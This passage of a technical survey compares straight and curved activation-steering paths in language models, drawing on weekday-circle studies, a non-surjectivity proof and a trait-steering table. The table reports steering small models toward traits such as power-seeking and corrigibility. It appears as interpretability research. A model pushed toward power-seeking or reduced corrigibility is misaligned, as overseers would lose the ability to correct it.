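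Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. In their view, a match found through a very complicated map still gives real control over the network, and in that minimal sense the network does implement the algorithm, though the match may not explain much. A good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs not used to fit the map, and a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to do that. On this view, linearity is a reasonable restriction only as far as it helps with prediction, and the right restriction may differ between networks and tasks.

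### Whether the objection reaches the recurrent networks

The magnitude-based edit succeeded although, by a rough count of learned numbers, it was no more flexible than the linear swaps that failed. It has 34 learned numbers per dimension, 30 for the token vectors and four for the scales, which makes 2,176 for a network with 64 dimensions. A rotation of a 64-dimensional space already has 2,016 free angles, and the linear swaps also had to learn which dimensions belong to which position. The form of the magnitude-based edit also came from a specific hypothesis, which the researchers had taken from the gates before fitting anything. There is therefore less reason to suspect that the edit, being non-linear, itself performed the computation credited to the network.

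The edit could also fail. It worked only 41% of the time in the 64-dimensional networks with blank inputs, compared with 87% in the original networks of the same size. The blank-input networks solve the task perfectly but can't peel an onion representation. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps hardly distinguished trained networks from untrained ones, let alone two solutions to the same task.

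The edit's success in the large networks weakens the evidence, because those networks have linear subspaces. The edit is flexible enough there to reproduce the effects of a different code, and the learned scales may partly do the same in the small networks. A test could fit the scales on the first six positions and use the formula for $s_j$ to predict the last three. The predictions should hold if the network shrinks each token by a steady factor, but would probably fail if the scales merely fit the training positions.

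## Straight and curved paths through activation space

An experimenter can move a network from one value of a concept to another by averaging the activations for each value and stepping along the straight line between the two averages. Adding a growing multiple of the difference of means does essentially this. The endpoints are averages of natural activations, but the points between them may be unlike anything the network computes on ordinary text. Several groups have therefore tried curved paths that stay closer to natural activations. These paths often work better, but it isn't obvious what that implies about how the network represents the concept.

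### Halfway between two days

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two days that are $k$ days apart is $\cos(\pi k/7)$ from the centre. This distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart, such as Monday and Thursday. The last midpoint is far from every day, because each day is at a distance of 1 from the centre.

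The effect on the output depends on the later layers. In the simplest case, each day's logit is a fixed multiple, say 5, of the inner product of the activation with that day's position. An activation at Monday then gives Monday a probability of 76%, and Tuesday and Sunday 12% each. The table shows the output halfway from Monday to Thursday, first around the circle and then along the straight line. The last column is for another made-up network, which also uses a multiple of 5 but gives each day a direction perpendicular to all the others instead of a position on a circle.

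| Day | Circle, curved path | Circle, straight path | Perpendicular directions, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.6% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
| Tuesday | 48.3% | 29.2% | 3.4% |
| Wednesday | 48.3% | 29.2% | 3.4% |
| Thursday | 1.6% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
| Friday to Sunday, together | 0.1% | 14.2% | 10.2% |

On the circle, the straight path still favours Tuesday and Wednesday at this point, but much less clearly. With perpendicular directions, the straight path goes from Monday to Thursday without making the days between them likely. In both networks, everything between the shift and the softmax is linear. Odd outputs halfway along a straight path can therefore occur without non-linear later layers or a circle.

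### Curves fitted to activations and to outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions whose answers have a natural order: weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They intervened at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the prompt, from which the model gives its answer. They fitted two curves for each task:

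1. They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer, such as every question whose answer is Wednesday.
2. They kept the first 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve through the averages in order, closing it for weekdays and months. This is the activation manifold.
3. They averaged the output probabilities in the same way, took their square roots and fitted a second curve through the results. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so every output is a point on a sphere, and the straight-line distance between two points is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

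The straight path mixes the two average activations $h_0$ and $h_1$. The curved path mixes their positions $u_0$ and $u_1$ along the curve instead, and a function $s$ turns each position back into an activation:

$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad\qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

The researchers replaced the activation with each of 50 points along each path and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. On the curved path, the probability moved through the intermediate days in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single answer. The jumps look more like the last column of the table above than the flat circle, so the seven averages probably differ along more than two dimensions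 at this layer.

To measure how natural the outputs were, they took the distance between each output distribution $p$ and the nearest point $q$ on the output curve,

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

and added up the distances over the 50 points. The sum inside the logarithm is an overlap, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no possible answer. Dividing each total by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives the typical overlap at one point, shown in the last two columns.

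| Task | Total distance, curved | Total distance, straight | Overlap, curved | Overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

On average, the straight path's outputs are about 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as the curved path's, but the distance itself differs greatly between the tasks. With two possible answers, an overlap of 0.98 is like the difference between giving one of them a probability of 90% and giving it 75%. An overlap of 0.76 is like the difference between 90% and 27%. So for weekdays the straight path's outputs were usually quite close to natural ones, though the average includes points near the ends, where both paths should do well. For ages, the straight path's outputs were far from natural.

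Besides the shape of the path, the two methods differ in how much of the activation they change. Straight steering replaced the whole activation, whereas curved steering changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of curved steering's advantage could come from keeping the rest, and testing a straight path within the same 64 components would show how much.

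The curve also passes exactly through every day's average. Its path from Monday to Thursday therefore goes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where one would expect natural outputs, while the straight path misses both. A curve drawn through seven perpendicular directions in calendar order would have the same advantage, even though the space between those directions means nothing. A fairer comparison would use a chain of short straight lines from each day to the next. If the averages were evenly spaced on a circle, this chain would never come closer to the centre than 0.90 of the radius.

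Wurgaft and colleagues also found that distances along the two curves match closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with a correlation of only 0.36 for ages. These results are less impressive than they look, because both curves pass through the same values in the same order. If the steps are of similar length, the distance between two values along either curve depends mostly on the number of steps between them. Perpendicular directions would again give an almost perfect match along the curve, while straight-line distances would all be equal and so would not match at all.

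### Searching backwards from natural outputs

In a second experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues worked from outputs back to activations. They chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search began on the straight line between the two averages and could change 32 principal components. They measured how close the path came to the activation curve using an $R^2$ score, which is 1 when the path lies exactly on the curve.

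| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is better evidence than the first experiment in one respect, because the search never used the activation curve. The weekday outputs have only seven free numbers (one probability for each day and one for everything else, which must add up to 1), so many different settings of the 32 components can produce the same output. The search could therefore have found a path elsewhere, but it moved towards the natural activations.

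For every task except weekdays, though, the researchers helped the search by penalising paths whose activations became much longer or shorter than those at the ends. Without the penalty, the search could take a shortcut through very long activations, so natural outputs are possible far from the curve. The target outputs also included a confident "Tuesday" and a confident "Wednesday", so the path would have been drawn towards each day in turn even if the network represented the days as seven separate states.

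They extended curved steering to two dimensions by assigning ordinary words to the cells of a 5-by-5 grid and prompting Llama with the words along a long random walk through it. The model learned the grid from the prompt alone. Steering along one coordinate of a fitted surface changed only the row or only the column, whereas steering along straight paths again produced jumps.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that steering should aim to find the right geometry instead of the right direction. They acknowledge that their concepts are unusually simple, because the answers are themselves the values of the concept, and that they studied only the next token. Whether refusal or sycophancy has a comparable curve is untested. They also fit their curves using prior knowledge of how the values relate to each other. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead learns the manifold from the activations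 without labels, but evaluates the result against the same output curve.

### Quantities that have values in between

It is hard to say what a network should output when its activations lie between those for Monday and Tuesday. Physical position and the mean of a set of numbers are easier cases because their intermediate values are meaningful.

To study position, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a simulated car rocking back and forth in a valley. When they moved the activation in a straight line from one position to another, the predicted frames showed a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. When they moved it along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. The curve almost closes on itself because the positions at the wall and at the goal have similar activations, so a straight line can skip the positions in between. The frames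 are more convincing evidence than the close match between the activation curve and the output curve (a correlation of 0.99), because the researchers calculated the output curve from the distances between activations, which partly guarantees the match.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The average activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 formed a curve. They then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Steering along a straight path made the predictions much too spread out by the time their mean reached 500, while steering along the curved path kept their standard deviation close to 100.

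A straight path could in principle have worked perfectly here. In a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-probability of a number $n$ is

$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,n \;-\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,n^2$$

plus a constant that is the same for every $n$. With $\sigma$ fixed, this is linear in $\mu$. If the model's outputs were exactly normal, mixing the activations for 300 and 700 in equal parts would give a mean of 500 and a standard deviation no larger than before (the rescaling before the logits could only make it smaller). The extra spread therefore suggests that the model's distributions aren't exactly normal, and flatter tails would be enough to explain it. For instance, if no log-probability fell more than 5 below the peak, the halfway mixture would make 300 about 61% as probable as 500, instead of 14%. So the failure may have more to do with how the model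 treats very unlikely numbers than with how it represents the mean.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the effects of the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ on the activations add. They took the displacement that each causes on its own and summed the two to predict the average activations for other combinations. The predictions did not match the real averages. This is more direct evidence about linearity than a steering result, because no later layer is involved. But the log-probabilities in the formula depend on $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$, and a network that stored those two quantities along straight directions would also fail this test. The choice of variables may therefore explain the failure, as with the black and white discs in Othello.

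Leaving the fitted curve isn't the same as leaving the natural activations, either. When the researchers switched the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through a prompt, the model's own predictions became broader, and took about 300 tokens to return to the right spread. A broad distribution is off the curve that they fitted, but this network produces one whenever its input changes in this way. (They note that all of their evidence comes from lists of numbers.)

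### Curved steering of behaviour

For traits such as power-seeking, nobody has an ordered list of values to draw a curve through. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses kernel principal component analysis, which in effect adds products of an activation's original numbers as extra coordinates and then finds the main directions of variation. The method shifts an activation by a fixed amount in this larger space and converts it back approximately, which gives a curved path in the original space. It then restores the part of the activation that the new coordinates missed.

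They compared this method with difference-of-means steering on eight traits in two small models. The first four rows show the change in how likely the model was to choose the answer with the trait, in percentage points. The other rows show the change in another model's rating of the text, out of 100.

| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
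|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

The curved method had the larger effect in 10 of the 16 comparisons, the straight method in five, and one was a tie. It is hard to draw a conclusion about curvature from these results. The method with the larger effect on a given trait can differ between the two models, as it does for rudeness. The curved method also shifts each input by a different amount and in a different direction, so straight shifts that varied between inputs might achieve part of its advantage. Raval and colleagues found that the best straight direction differs between clusters of inputs,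 but this would also happen without curvature if the network used different directions in different contexts.

Their separate evidence for curvature compares distances measured along a learned surface with straight-line distances. They expected a ratio near 1 for a flat space and found many larger ratios. But they measured the straight-line distances in the internal space of an autoencoder. A flat autoencoder that tripled every distance when decoding would give a ratio of 3 everywhere, so a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show that the space is curved.

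The clearest result comes from artificial activations on spheres of known curvature. Both methods did about equally well on nearly flat surfaces, but the straight method pushed points far off strongly curved ones. This supports the geometric argument but doesn't show how curved the surfaces in a language model are. Raval and colleagues tested no model larger than about 4 billion parameters.

### Steps instead of a smooth turn

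*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) argued that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle, rather than points on a continuous circle. A curve fitted through the seven weekday averages always has points between them, but the network may never use those points.

The researchers' first objection is that at layer 28 the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so moving the activation changes the logits fairly directly, and any gradual movement gives a gradual change. They therefore fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2, at the weekday's own token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." When they moved the activation around the circle in equal increments, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 changed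 the output much more smoothly.

They got the same contrast with the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues. The two interventions there differ in token as well as layer, since the early one has to act on the day in the question and the late one on the answer. However, in recordings from the layers after an early shift, the staircase also gets steeper from layer to layer.

They then measured how much a tiny change to the activation at layer 2 changes the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

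| Model | Changes along the circle | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The pattern is strong along the circle and modest otherwise, and it barely appears in GPT-2 XL. Removing the seven weekday tokens from the output before computing the probabilities made the changes smaller, but the seven peaks remained, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect those tokens.

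Given the activation plateaus in other experiments, one would expect low sensitivity around natural activations. But later layers sharpen gradual differences, so a stepped response at the output doesn't prove that the representation at layer 2 is stepped. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. A smooth response near the output and a stepped one near the input are both ambiguous. The better test is to look for ordinary text whose activations fall between those for two days.

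### Looking for something between the days

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues observed that the days of the week sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. Times of day could fill these gaps, since late on Monday is nearly Tuesday. When they added "very early" or "very late" before the day, the activations in Mistral 7B moved towards the previous or the next day. They concluded that the model can place intermediate times in the expected positions on the circle. This experiment read activations without changing them.

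Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts in Llama using 22 clock times, but the largest was only 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the weekdays, mostly along a separate direction.

They also intervened on prompts that end just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". If the space between Wednesday and Thursday stood for Wednesday evening, moving the activation halfway to Thursday should make the predicted hour later. This shift changed the average prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A shift of the same length along the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, with its component along the circle removed, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the opposite shift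 moved it 1.8 hours earlier. So the model seems to use time of day, but mostly along a direction separate from the circle, which fits the linear representation hypothesis better than a continuous circle does.

Positions between two days on the circle might also encode uncertainty about which day is meant. The researchers tested this with thousands of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly each favoured one day. If position around the circle encoded uncertainty, evenly balanced sentences should lie midway between the two days. Instead, their activations stayed in line with one of the two days and were 21–27% closer to the centre than those of sentences that committed to one day. For neighbouring days the two groups overlapped too much to tell apart, so the evidence comes from days that are two or three apart.

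Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in a larger Llama model. The model was less certain of the answer when it had to add more days, and the average activations for easier and harder questions formed separate circles, stacked into something like a curved cylinder. Steering around one of these circles kept the days in order, and the outputs were more uncertain on the circles for harder questions. Here too, uncertainty depended mainly on which circle an activation lay on.

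Finally, Gupta and colleagues collected about 50,000 short web page excerpts that each end in a weekday. The activations formed seven separate clusters after the researchers put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. Before the subtraction, the activations appeared to fill the gaps between days. Those for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. The subtraction reduced the spread to 0.23.

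Most of the spread had come from the earlier text, which moves all seven days by roughly the same vector. This is close to what the adding version of the linear hypothesis predicts, which is that the context contributes one vector and the day another. It also means that whether a region counts as empty can depend on the context. An activation that lies between Monday and Tuesday in the plane can be ordinary for one text and unnatural for another, so an experimenter has to compare it with activations from the same context.

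Gupta and colleagues don't regard the circle as an artefact. They limit their conclusion to the weekdays and leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. A concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete.

### Why a steered activation matches no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the activation that steering does. The idea is that prompts are made of tokens, so one can list them all, and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A shifted activation would have to land exactly on one of these points. The proof makes this precise:

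1. Take a steered activation and the activation of any other prompt, and let $g$ be the squared distance between them. The two match only if $g = 0$.
2. If the network uses smooth hidden units, $g$ is an analytic function of the network's weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
3. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random choice of weights has probability 0 of landing in it. The sine function, for example, is zero only at isolated points.
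4. For each pair of prompts, some choice of weights makes $g$ different from zero. A match therefore has probability 0 when the initial weights are random, and an earlier proof by other researchers implies that a finite amount of training doesn't change this.
5. There are only countably many prompts, so the probability of a match with any of them is still 0.

The fourth step is easy to prove for a random vector. Mishra and colleagues also prove it for a difference of means computed from at least two examples of each kind, which is harder because that vector depends on the same weights. Someone could choose a vector that makes one steered activation exactly match an activation from another prompt, but the next token's activation will almost surely differ.

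The theorem is about exact equality, which limits its implications for steering. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. A steered activation could likewise be so close to a natural one that the difference has no effect on any later layer. Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work, and their proof doesn't cover rounding in real hardware.

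The theorem is also no reason to prefer curved paths over straight ones. The same counting argument should apply to points on a fitted curve, and even to the average activation for Monday, which no single prompt produces. If interventions had to exactly match an activation that some prompt produces, almost every intervention in this field would fail, including those that work.

### Reading a bad straight path

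When a straight path gives worse results than a curved one, there are at least three possible explanations, and they predict different things about the space between two values.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous curved code | Ordinary inputs with intermediate values lie along the curve, and moving there changes behaviour as a real change in the value would | Fairly good for the car's position; mixed for the mean of a list of numbers; against it for weekdays |
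| Separate states | Nothing natural lies between the values, and a chain of straight lines through the states does as well as a curve | Good for weekdays in Llama and Mistral, weaker in GPT-2 XL; nobody has reported the chain test |
| Off-distribution activations only | Midpoints go wrong even for concepts that have a good straight direction, if the two ends are far enough apart | Likely to contribute everywhere; no study has measured its share |

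All three agree that the straight path leaves the natural activations. The bad results count against one linear account, in which the values lie in order along a line and later layers read the position on it. If ages were stored that way at layer 28, the straight path from 36 to 91 would pass through the ages in between in order. The results are compatible with each value having its own direction, because the network with seven perpendicular directions produces the same jumps. They also don't test whether a concept adds to the rest of the activation, though the excerpts from web pages suggest that the weekdays roughly do.

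The chain of short straight lines would help to separate the first two explanations if there are real values between the points it connects. For the lists of numbers, an experimenter could draw a chain through the averages for 300, 400 and 500, then check whether the curve works better than the chain at 350 and 450, where the correct output is known. This check isn't possible for weekdays until someone finds an input that belongs between two of them.
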